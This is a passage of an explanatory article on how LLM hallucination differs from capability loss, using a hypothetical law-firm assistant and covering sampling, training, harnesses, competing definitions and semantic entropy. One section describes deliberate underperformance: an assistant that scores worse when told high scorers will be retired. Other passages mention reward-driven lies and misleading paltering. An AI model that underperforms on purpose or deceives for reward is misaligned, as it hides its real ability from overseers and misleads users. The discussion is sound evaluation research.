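# Hallucination in large language models and how it differs from systematic capability loss

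## How a language model produces an answer and where errors enter

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it computes which word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, as do the assistants that many law firms, hospitals and software companies now use. Users commonly complain that a model states something false as fluently as it states facts, an error that researchers call hallucination. They also complain that a system now does worse at a job it used to do well, which is a loss of capability. Both problems produce wrong answers, but establishing each requires different evidence.

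In a hypothetical law firm, lawyers use an assistant that runs on a commercial language model. In March, an associate asks it for legal authority showing that a court may accept an appeal filed two days late. The assistant cites *Harlan v. Port Meridian Freight*, a case that does not exist, and gives a court, a year and a quotation from the judgment. The firm also uses the assistant to calculate filing deadlines, and a paralegal checks every date by hand. In April, the vendor updates the assistant. The paralegal corrects 4 out of 100 dates in the month before the update and 12 out of 100 in the month after.

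The firm can check whether the citation is true by searching the court's records, without knowing how the assistant performed in February. But no single wrong deadline can show whether the system has become worse, because the assistant got some dates wrong before the update as well. To judge that, the firm needs the old error rate, the new one, and some reason to think that the gap between 4 and 12 is more than luck.

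### Predicting one token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are often whole words but sometimes pieces of words or punctuation marks. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a primer for researchers, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI gives a figure of 201,088 for its gpt-oss models. Dividing text this way affects what models get wrong. Until recently, Barolo writes, they miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as numbered chunks rather than as ten letters. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, notes that "123" may be kept whole while "124" is split in two, and concludes that this prevents models from learning the ordinary rules for carrying digits. Numbers are indeed split unevenly, but that conclusion is too strong for models that now prove research-level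 theorems.

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is", after which a model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. Bonn housed the West German government for four decades, so many accurate sentences put it next to those words. The probabilities measure how well each token fits the text so far, based on the training text, and the calculation does not mark continuations as true or false.

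The conversion from scores to probabilities has one adjustable setting, the temperature, written τ. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Krishnamurthy illustrates it with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | cat | ball | car |
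|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

(The paper's figures for "cat" at temperatures 0.5 and 2 are 0.90 and 0.46, which do not quite follow from the formula.) A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. The system then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. At temperature 1, it picks "car" as the thing the dog chases about one time in ten. Services usually exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes keeping only the most likely words, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999, to avoid nonsense.

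The model adds the new token to the text, then uses the longer text to compute fresh probabilities for the next one. Krishnamurthy argues that an early error therefore affects every later prediction, and that the network has no strong tendency to return to the facts, so an answer can continue coherently in the wrong direction. Krishnamurthy bases this on the equations and runs no experiment, but it fits the law firm example well. Once the text contains "Harlan v.", the most likely continuation is a second party, then a court and a year, whether or not the case exists.

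Random sampling is the obvious reason the same question gets different answers. But even at temperature 0, where the system always takes the top token, a working server often gives different outputs for identical inputs. Barolo writes that identical inputs always produce identical outputs at temperature 0, which is true only in theory. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers gave an open model, Qwen3, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

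The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to swap their ranking. The engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new arithmetic was slower. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

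"Queens" and "New York City" are both correct answers for Feynman's birthplace, since Queens is part of the city. A difference in wording therefore doesn't prove that either answer is wrong. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on a false token will produce the same false answer almost every time.

### How training sets the probabilities

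The scores come from the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first phase, pretraining, developers run trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code through the model. At every position the model predicts the next token, and the training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. In the toy example at temperature 1, the penalty is 0.42 if the next word is "cat" and 2.31 if it is "car". The program then changes the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. It treats accurate and false sentences in the text alike. The training text also ends at some date. GPT-5, as Barolo notes, came out in August 2025 with training data that ended in September 2024, so a judgment from the spring of 2025 could not have shaped its weights.

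Pretraining produces a model that completes documents. Given "Which cases allow late appeals?", it may well continue with more exam questions instead of answering. Anthropic's documentation describes such models as "not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions". To address this in post-training, developers first train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, used about 13,000. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, some process scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

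Much depends on where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs or lists of answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences and supplies the scores. For mathematics and programming, developers can use an automatic checker instead, such as a program that runs the model's code against tests. Krishnamurthy shows that both fit one objective. Training looks for the model π that maximizes

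$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *R* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and the KL term measures how far π has moved from an earlier version of the model, π_ref. The number β sets how strongly training resists that movement, which protects skills that the model already has. The two jobs at the law firm sit on different sides of this divide. A program can check a filing deadline, because only one date is right. Whether a legal memo is persuasive is a matter for human raters, and raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one.

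Automatic checkers also led to reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before the final answer. The steps help because the network does a fixed amount of computation per token. As Barolo explains, earlier models often failed at hard problems because they answered within a token or two. To calculate a filing deadline, a reasoning model would work out the date of the judgment, the length of the period, the days that do not count, and whether the last day falls on a weekend. Many services have an effort setting that controls how much of this text the model produces. In some, including GPT-5, it has replaced the temperature setting.

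### The context window and the harness

A model's weights stay fixed while it answers. Anything else the answer draws on has to be in the context window, the text that the model can process at one time. This includes the question, the earlier conversation, any documents, and the answer so far. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes the context window as "working memory". Anthropic says its flagship models can hold up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Barolo notes, however, that text in the middle of a long context often influences the answer less than text at either end.

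In retrieval, a search program looks through a collection, such as a database of judgments, and inserts the most relevant passages into the context alongside the user's question. The model's weights do not change, but the text it continues now contains real case names, which are therefore much more likely to appear in the answer. Krishnamurthy writes that retrieval makes the rate of hallucination far smaller on questions that depend on facts, but states this as an inequality and does not measure it. The claim holds only where the search finds something relevant.

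Engineers call the software around a model its harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the term most broadly, as all code, configuration and execution logic that is not the model itself. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the vendor places before the user's question), the tools, and settings such as temperature and length limits. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) also records a narrower use, in which "scaffolding" means the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" means only the program that runs the loop. The broad sense is more practical for tracing an error because a user can rarely tell the two layers apart.

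A model cannot search a database, but it can generate a structured request for a search. The harness carries out the search, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. A good harness can greatly improve what the same weights achieve. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture in algebraic geometry, even with guidance from experts. The same model inside a harness called Pharos found one in 20 hours without human help. Liu worked on these systems and selected the example, so it shows what a harness can do at its best rather than what one usually does.

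### One request through four stages

Suppose the associate asks for a case on late appeals. The weights contain detailed patterns of legal citation, such as how parties' names look, which courts exist and how judges phrase a holding, but no index of judgments that the model can look up. The model can therefore produce a plausible continuation that is not based on fact, and this is most likely for cases that seldom appear in the training text. Further training on new material can also make a model worse at a particular task by overwriting what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

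When a model runs on serving hardware, its computation can differ from what the weights specify. Usually the difference is harmless rounding. Occasionally it is a real fault, as in August 2025, when a misconfiguration at Anthropic put Thai and Chinese characters into some answers to English questions.

Errors in the harness come from its instructions, its settings or the code that passes data to and from the model. If the firm's case search times out and the harness passes on an empty result, the model may supply a citation from its weights alone, and the associate will see no difference. A change of settings can also make answers worse even when the weights could still produce good ones. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes in the software around its models, one of which lowered the default reasoning effort.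 Developers who used the same models directly through the API were unaffected.

The last source of error is the context, where text may be missing, out of date or wrong. An assistant given last year's list of court holidays can reason perfectly and still produce the wrong deadline. If the harness shortens a long file to fit the context window and drops the page with the date of judgment, the model has to continue without it. Krishnamurthy distinguishes this sharply from catastrophic forgetting, because the weights are intact and putting the page back restores the skill at once.

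The vendor's April update could have changed any of these. It may have included new weights, or it may just as easily have added one sentence to the system prompt or shortened the limit on attached files. The 12 wrong dates the paralegal counted are consistent with any of these changes.

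## What counts as a hallucination and what counts as capability loss

Researchers use the word "hallucination" to mean at least five things. *Harlan v. Port Meridian Freight*, the case that the law firm's assistant invented, is a hallucination under nearly all of these definitions. A filing deadline that is off by a day is a hallucination under some and an ordinary mistake under others. The definitions differ mainly because researchers wrote them for different purposes. Capability loss needs a different kind of definition because it describes a change in a system rather than a fault in one answer.

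### Unfaithful to a source, or false about the world

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to 2019 research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then adopted it for any statement in a summary that the source document does not support. A translation or summary has to stick to its source text, and anyone with that text can check whether it does. Under this definition, even a true statement can be a hallucination. If a summary of a judgment adds that the judge has since retired, and the judgment does not mention this, the addition is a hallucination even if the judge did retire.

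Researchers divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor refutes. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. In a summary of that article, the claim that the FDA rejected the vaccine is an intrinsic hallucination, and the claim that China has started testing a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic one.

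Once people began asking chatbots questions without attaching a document, there was often no source to compare the answer with, so many researchers now check whether a statement is true. "Charles Lindbergh was the first to walk on the moon", another of Cossio's examples, is false whatever the user supplied. Researchers call this a factuality error, as opposed to a faithfulness error.

The same answer can be a hallucination by one of the two standards and correct by the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering would call it correct.

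Some researchers use a third standard, the training data. Cossio, for instance, describes extrinsic hallucinations as text that is inconsistent with that data. This standard is fair when the training data ended before the judgment in question. But it also means that a falsehood repeated from the training data doesn't count as a hallucination, even though the person who relied on the answer was still misinformed.

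### Confident errors only

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define a hallucination more narrowly, as a wrong answer that the model gives without expressing any doubt. This excludes abstentions, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know, and hedged answers such as "I am not sure but maybe ...". They argue that current models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so requiring an error to sound plausible excludes almost no errors. They also consider an unhedged error more dangerous, because it gives the reader no cue to check.

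The law firm might well draw the line elsewhere. "I am not certain, but you may be thinking of *Harlan*" still contains an invented case, which an associate in a hurry could cite. Where the line is drawn also has a large effect on the numbers. Kim and colleagues sorted the questions that two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had answered wrongly. When the instructions asked only for an answer, they classed 98% as hallucinations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of hallucinations fell to 68%, with no change to the models' weights.

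Part of that drop comes from how the researchers label questions. They put a question in the uncertain group if the model never answers it correctly and expresses doubt at least once, across all the wordings and settings they try. A model could confidently give the wrong answer *Harlan* nine times and say "I don't know" on the tenth, and the question would no longer count as a hallucination. That fits poorly with a definition based on confident answers.

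Most researchers do not use the definition either. Kim and colleagues read 91 papers about text with "hallucination" in the title, published from 2021 to 2025 at five leading conferences. They found these definitions:

| What the paper means by hallucination | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error, confident or not | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a source | 21% |
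| Output that contradicts itself | 4% |

They also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first author on a hallucination paper. Of these, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 reported doing so in their own work. The sample is small, and the question was broader than the proposed definition because "uncertainty" covered both the doubts a model expresses in words and the estimates researchers compute from its probabilities. A respondent could want to distinguish hallucination from those estimates and still call a made-up claim a hallucination when the model had hedged it.

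### Claims that do not match a stated world

Liu and colleagues take a different approach. They define hallucination as inaccurate world modeling that a user can observe, and they require anyone who uses the word to say which world they mean. Their definition has four parts. The reference world *W* contains what is true for the task, such as a document, a database or the current state of a web page. The view *V* is the part of that world the model can see. The conflict policy *P* settles which source takes priority when two disagree. The truth function *T* then marks each claim as true, false or unknown. If *C*(*y*) is the set of claims in an output *y*, given in response to an input *x*, the output is a hallucination when

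$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \ \text{ such that } \ T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

In one example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia and describes it as a place on the east coast above New York. A search retrieves a document stating that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the east coast, and that the country has two million people. If retrieved documents take priority, the truth of the population claim is unknown, but the claims about the capital and its location are false, so the output is a hallucination.

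The definition also covers systems that take actions. Liu and colleagues describe an agent instructed to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent has hallucinated if it tries to click a nonexistent Submit button, but has made a planning error if it describes the page accurately and then clicks the wrong button.

This is the most useful of the definitions for comparing studies, because a claim such as "40% fewer hallucinations" means little until the reader knows the standard used. But it doesn't fully cover the older definitions, although Liu and colleagues say it does. The older definition includes additions that the source neither supports nor refutes. Under the formula, these would normally be "unknown" and therefore not hallucinations, unless the evaluator treats every unsupported claim as false. Liu and colleagues also exclude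 hedged statements such as "X is likely true" unless the model states something testable, such as a 70% probability.

Liu and colleagues want to exclude what they call incentive errors, in which training has taught a model to sound confident even though it may have information that it is uncertain. But the formula uses only the output, so it cannot distinguish these errors from other false claims. To apply the exclusion, an evaluator would need evidence of what happened inside the model, which someone with a single wrong answer rarely has.

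### Logic, arithmetic and other mistakes

Cossio's taxonomy is much broader. It includes fabricated people and court cases, but also contradictions, outdated facts, irrelevant replies, and failures to follow instructions, such as answering in English when the user asked for Spanish. It classifies a wrong sum in a step-by-step solution as a "logical inconsistency", a category that makes up 19% of hallucinations in a count Cossio cites.

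The argument for such a broad definition is that all these errors look alike to the user, who sees a fluent answer that turns out to be wrong. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluScope*, also define hallucination broadly, for models that handle images as well as text. They separate perception errors, such as misidentifying an object in a picture, from reasoning errors, in which the model draws a faulty inference from what it has correctly extracted. Having the model look at the picture again can fix a perception error but often can't fix a reasoning error. When they told one model where its answer went wrong, what type of error it was and why it happened, its accuracy rose from 69% to 81%. This is good evidence for sorting errors by type, but not for calling them all hallucinations.

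If every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, the word just means "error", and using it that way can lead people to choose the wrong remedy. A firm that calls its 12 wrong deadlines hallucinations may try to fix them by connecting the assistant to a database of judgments, which does not help a model that miscounts days.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore study only answers that are "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the sampling process. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, although the instructions were identical.

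They exclude three kinds of error that can look the same from outside:

- falsehoods that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, such as common misconceptions
- "lies" that a model produces in pursuit of a reward
- systematic failures of reasoning or generalization

They exclude these errors because the mechanisms differ, and they consider it unhelpful to put them all in one category. The exclusion also fits their method, since semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers differ in meaning, cannot flag an error that the model repeats every time.

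### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Farquhar and colleagues call arbitrary errors confabulations, borrowing a clinical term for false accounts that patients give without intending to deceive. Kim and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite, a confident error that persists through every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try. If some variation produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", which people answer with "two" even though they know it was Noah.

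The sotorasib error is therefore a confabulation in the 2024 paper and a semantic illusion in the 2026 one. This difference in terms is easy to miss when comparing the papers, especially since they share an author, Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford.

"Arbitrary error" and "persistent error" are clearer names, but the same question can show both. An error is arbitrary if the wrong answer changes from one attempt to the next, and persistent if the model gets the question wrong on every attempt. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 about the function of STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids. One answer linked the protein to a growth-control pathway, another to the cell's internal skeleton and a third to the recombination of chromosomes. These answers are arbitrary, and if no rewording of the question produces the right one, the error is persistent too. An assistant that invents a different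 case name each time the associate asks would also be making both kinds of error.

### The dispute over the word

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there. Language models given a text prompt do not perceive anything, and critics add that the metaphor makes software sound like a person. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such metaphors need care, but keep the word because its wide use reflects a real and important phenomenon. Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to replace such a well-established term.

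*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) calls "hallucination" a subjective judgment that a person makes about the output after the fact, since the model produces true and false text by the same process. The paper reports that three OpenAI models, when asked for the standard academic references on a technical topic, gave plausible but untrue ones. The process is indeed the same, but whether a reference exists is not a subjective matter. People identify most errors after the fact, and that doesn't make the errors subjective.

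In 2024 the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to whether a statement is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. They argue that ChatGPT fits this description because its designers built it to produce convincing text, with accuracy at best a by-product. They also think that calling its errors hallucinations leads people to the wrong fixes, because it implies that the system merely misperceives the facts and needs only better inputs. They are confident that ChatGPT produces "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They suggest more tentatively that it may also produce "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to.

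One objection is that a program without a mind cannot be indifferent to anything. Fisher (2024) adds that a model without intentions may not say anything at all, just as the wind says nothing when it sounds like "shhh" in the trees. Fisher therefore redefines bullshitting without mental states, as responding to a factual question with a claim that the system has not first assessed for truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) reaches a similar position, "bullshit without bullshitter", by looking at whether training rewards a system for seeming convincing regardless of accuracy.

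In Fisher's version, whether the charge holds depends on the particular system. In October 2023, ChatGPT responded to a prompt from Fisher with a detailed story about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond in front of photographers. A month later, it responded to the same prompt with a statement that no such incident was on record. Fisher concludes that models can bullshit but don't have to, if developers add suitable safeguards. The example is suggestive, but it includes only one answer from each month, so chance could explain the difference.

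*Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses a Bullshit Index to measure indifference to truth, and reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback is associated with more of it. One effect was more paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. A check for false statements would miss paltering, so the concept of bullshit captures something that "hallucination" leaves out. Routledge (2025) still rejects the concept in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, arguing that the critique has implausible implications and that its rhetoric is counterproductive in education.

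The main problem with using "bullshit" to classify a wrong answer is that the term describes how a system produces text. If the label is correct, it applies to a real case citation as much as to *Harlan*, so it cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones. It is also no use for wrong deadlines. A more practical definition combines the two oldest standards with confidence. Under this definition, a hallucination is a confident, plausible statement that is false or that lacks support in the source it purports to follow. If the statement contains an invented item, such as a citation, quotation, person or event, it is also a fabrication.

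### Capability loss and its baseline

A capability loss is a lower success rate on a class of tasks than a baseline, which is either an earlier version of the same model or service or another configuration of it. Suppose the assistant gets 96 of 100 deadlines right in the month before the update and 88 of 100 after it. This is a loss compared with the month before, but it would be an improvement if the baseline were a rate of 85 in 100 from a year earlier. A report of a capability loss is therefore incomplete unless it names the baseline and the class of tasks.

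Capability loss can also exist between two configurations of the same assistant. If the assistant gets 88 deadlines right at its default effort setting and 96 at a higher one, the default setting has a capability loss relative to the higher one, even if nobody has updated anything.

Hallucination and capability loss can overlap. If an assistant used to invent 2 citations in every 100 and now invents 6, each invented citation is a hallucination, and the drop from 98 to 94 real citations is a capability loss if it is more than chance variation. Hallucinations can also become rarer while capability declines. If the vendor instructs the assistant to abstain when in doubt, it might invent fewer citations but also decline questions it used to answer correctly. Its success rate would then fall, and the service would be worse for users who valued those answers.

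### Capability limits and deliberate underperformance

A capability limit is a class of tasks that the model could never do reliably. If the assistant has always failed to read handwritten filing stamps, the firm has a serious problem, but the assistant hasn't lost a capability, and going back to the March version would not help. Limits also depend on the configuration. GPT-6 Astra needed the Pharos harness to find its proof, so its failure without a harness did not show a limit of the weights.

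Claims about permanent limits need particular care. A language model can decline to answer by continuing the text with "I don't know", and the results of Kim and colleagues show that a single instruction can make even small models do this much more often. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue the opposite in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. They say hallucination is "not a random slip" but a consequence of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, because it forces a model to continue and gives it no way to decline.

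Cossio relies on a mathematical proof that hallucination is inevitable for any computable model. In that proof, *f*(*s*) is the one correct answer to the question *s*, and *h*[*i*] is the model after stage *i* of its training. The model hallucinates if

$$\forall i \ \ \exists s: \ h[i](s) \neq f(s)$$

At every stage of training, the model gets at least one question wrong. The proof lists the stages and the questions side by side, then constructs an *f* whose answer to question *i* differs from the model's answer at stage *i*.

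The argument is valid, but it defines "hallucination" as any answer other than the correct one, including a wrong sum or "I don't know". The proof establishes a capability limit, because it shows that no model can answer every computable question correctly. It does not show that a model must invent court cases. It also does not show how often a model will be wrong on the questions people actually ask, since it chooses the correct answers specifically to differ from the model's.

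In deliberate underperformance, by contrast, the system could do the task under the same settings, but its output falls short because something in its training or prompt favors a poor result. For example, a test's instructions might say that the firm will retire any assistant scoring above 90%. If the score drops to 70%, then returns to 96% once that sentence is deleted, the assistant had the skill all along. The practical test is whether removing the reason to do badly restores performance. "Deliberate" need not imply a human-like intention. A vendor that lowers the effort setting to save money also makes a deliberate choice, but the result is an ordinary capability loss, because the assistant then does worse whether or not the prompt gives it a reason to.

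### Three separate questions

A language model's error can concern a fact or a step of reasoning, it can be arbitrary or consistent, and it can be judged against the truth or against a baseline. These three distinctions can vary separately, but people often conflate them by picturing a hallucination as a random false fact and a capability loss as a systematic decline in reasoning.

A model that has absorbed the common but false belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from space may repeat it every time. Reasoning errors can vary arbitrarily, as when an assistant gives April 1 as a deadline on one attempt and April 2 on the next. A capability loss can affect factual accuracy. If an update breaks the firm's case search, the assistant will get more citations wrong while its arithmetic stays as good as before. A loss can also look random to users, as with the stray Thai and Chinese characters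 at Anthropic, which appeared in only some answers.

Hallucination and capability loss differ only in the standard of comparison. Evaluators identify a hallucination by comparing an answer with the truth or a source, and a capability loss by comparing two success rates. In either case, whether the error is factual or logical and whether it repeats are clues to its cause.

### Six outputs under five definitions

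The table applies the five definitions of hallucination to six outputs that the law firm might receive. Kim and colleagues recognize that researchers can measure errors against facts, a source or an instruction, and their column assumes that a grader checks facts.

| Output | Unfaithful to a source | False about the world | Confident error (Kim and colleagues) | World modeling (Liu and colleagues) | Broad taxonomy (Cossio) |
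|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites *Harlan* with no documents attached | No source to check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I am not sure, but it may be *Harlan*" | No source to check | Yes | No | Outside its scope | Yes |
| Summary of a judgment adds, correctly, that the judge has retired | Yes | No | No | No, "unknown" | Yes |
| States that 30 days after March 3 is April 1 (it is April 2) | No source to check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
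| Wrong deadline, correctly worked out from last year's list of court holidays | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on which source takes priority | Yes |
| Accurate answer in English when the associate asked for Spanish | No | No | No | No | Yes |

There is no column for capability loss because a single output cannot show it. The category that Farquhar and colleagues use is also missing, because one attempt cannot settle whether an error belongs in it. The April 1 error, for example, belongs there if a second attempt gives a different date.

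Liu and colleagues' definition is the most useful for an engineer because it specifies what information the system had and which source should have taken priority. In the case of the outdated holiday list, the engineer can use it to trace the error to the list and see that the model doesn't need to change. An engineer responsible for updates also needs a baseline for each class of tasks.

An evaluator who compares models should follow Kim and colleagues in reporting confident errors separately from expressions of doubt. A single error rate does not distinguish a model that invents cases from one that says it has found none. Ideally, the evaluator would also report hedged inventions separately from plain abstentions, because a model that hedges about an invented case has still given a false answer.

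For a court, the most workable standard is whether a statement is false about the world. Court records can show that *Harlan* does not exist, and nobody has to establish how confident the assistant sounded or whether it would invent the same case again. If the dispute is about the April update, the court instead needs a baseline. That may be the performance the vendor promised in the contract, which could be higher or lower than what the firm was getting in March.

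## Testing a single wrong answer by asking again

When a language model gives a wrong answer, repeating the question word for word shows whether the answer changes through random sampling alone. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, uses this method. The re-elicitation test, which Kim and colleagues published in October 2026, uses rewording instead, which shows whether the model can give the right answer at all.

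An associate can compute semantic entropy without knowing the right answer, so they can use it as a warning before searching the court's records. But the re-elicitation test requires the right answer, because it sorts errors that someone has already found.

### Semantic entropy

Suppose the associate asks which case established that a court may accept an appeal filed two days late. The procedure has three steps:

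1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues took ten answers at temperature 1.
2. Sort the answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers share a cluster if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other has to be true as well.
3. Compute the entropy of the clusters. This number is zero when all the answers fall into one cluster, and it grows as they spread over more.

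A language model can compare the answers in step 2. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5, giving it the question and two answers and asking whether one answer entailed the other. The prompt has to include the question because an answer's meaning depends on it. "Paris" on its own entails nothing about France, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". A measure that compared only the wording would count those two replies as a disagreement.

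If *p*(*c*) is the share of the answers that fall into cluster *c*, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

This is the "discrete" version, which only counts answers. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and some commercial services do not disclose those probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

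Say that five of the ten answers cite *Harlan v. Port Meridian Freight*, three cite *Dunmore v. Castell Shipping* and two cite *Okafor v. Tidewater Lines*, all of them invented. Then

$$SE = -(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 \approx 1.03$$

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. If the ten answers cite ten different cases, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers. If all ten cite *Harlan*, they form one cluster with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero because ln 1 = 0, even though every answer is wrong.

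Semantic entropy measures disagreement among the answers, and the user has to infer error from it. A model that names the same real case ten times also scores zero, and the score would still be 1.03 if the five matching answers were correct and only the other five were wrong.

That inference fails when a question has several right answers. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, give the example of how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, where 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction. The associate's question has the same problem, since several real cases may support a late appeal. "In which year did the court decide *Harlan*?" is a better question to repeat. A real case has one year of decision, so getting different years would be much stronger evidence of an invention.

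Mistakes in the clustering can also distort the score. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the question. In a blog post, the researchers describe the opposite mistake. A model asked what encephalitis inflames gave both "brain" and "central nervous system", and the program treated these as the same answer. The researchers strongly recommend checking real examples from one's own use before relying on the method. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, add that the result can depend on the order in which the program processes the answers. They propose graded membership instead of all-or-nothing clusters.

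### What the 2024 experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five collections covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Some of the collections supply a passage containing the answer, but the researchers withheld it because the models made too few errors when they had it.

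They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. These are the averages over the 30 combinations of model and collection:

| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement in meaning | 0.790 |
| *P*(True) | The model's own verdict on its answer, after it has seen its alternatives | 0.698 |
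| Naive entropy | Disagreement in exact wording | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The grading counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors that semantic entropy cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors. They also infer that a large share of these models' errors were arbitrary, because methods that can detect other kinds of error still did worse.

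Longer texts need an extra step because two versions of a paragraph may cover different facts. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy of the answers, averaged across the questions, identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. A law firm could check a memo the same way by turning each citation into questions about its court, year and parties.

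Farquhar and colleagues say that about five samples are enough, and that the whole test takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer. They think a low score lets a user be "moderately confident" that the answer is not a careless error. They warn that the test misses errors outside their definition, such as misconceptions learned in training.

### Errors that do not vary

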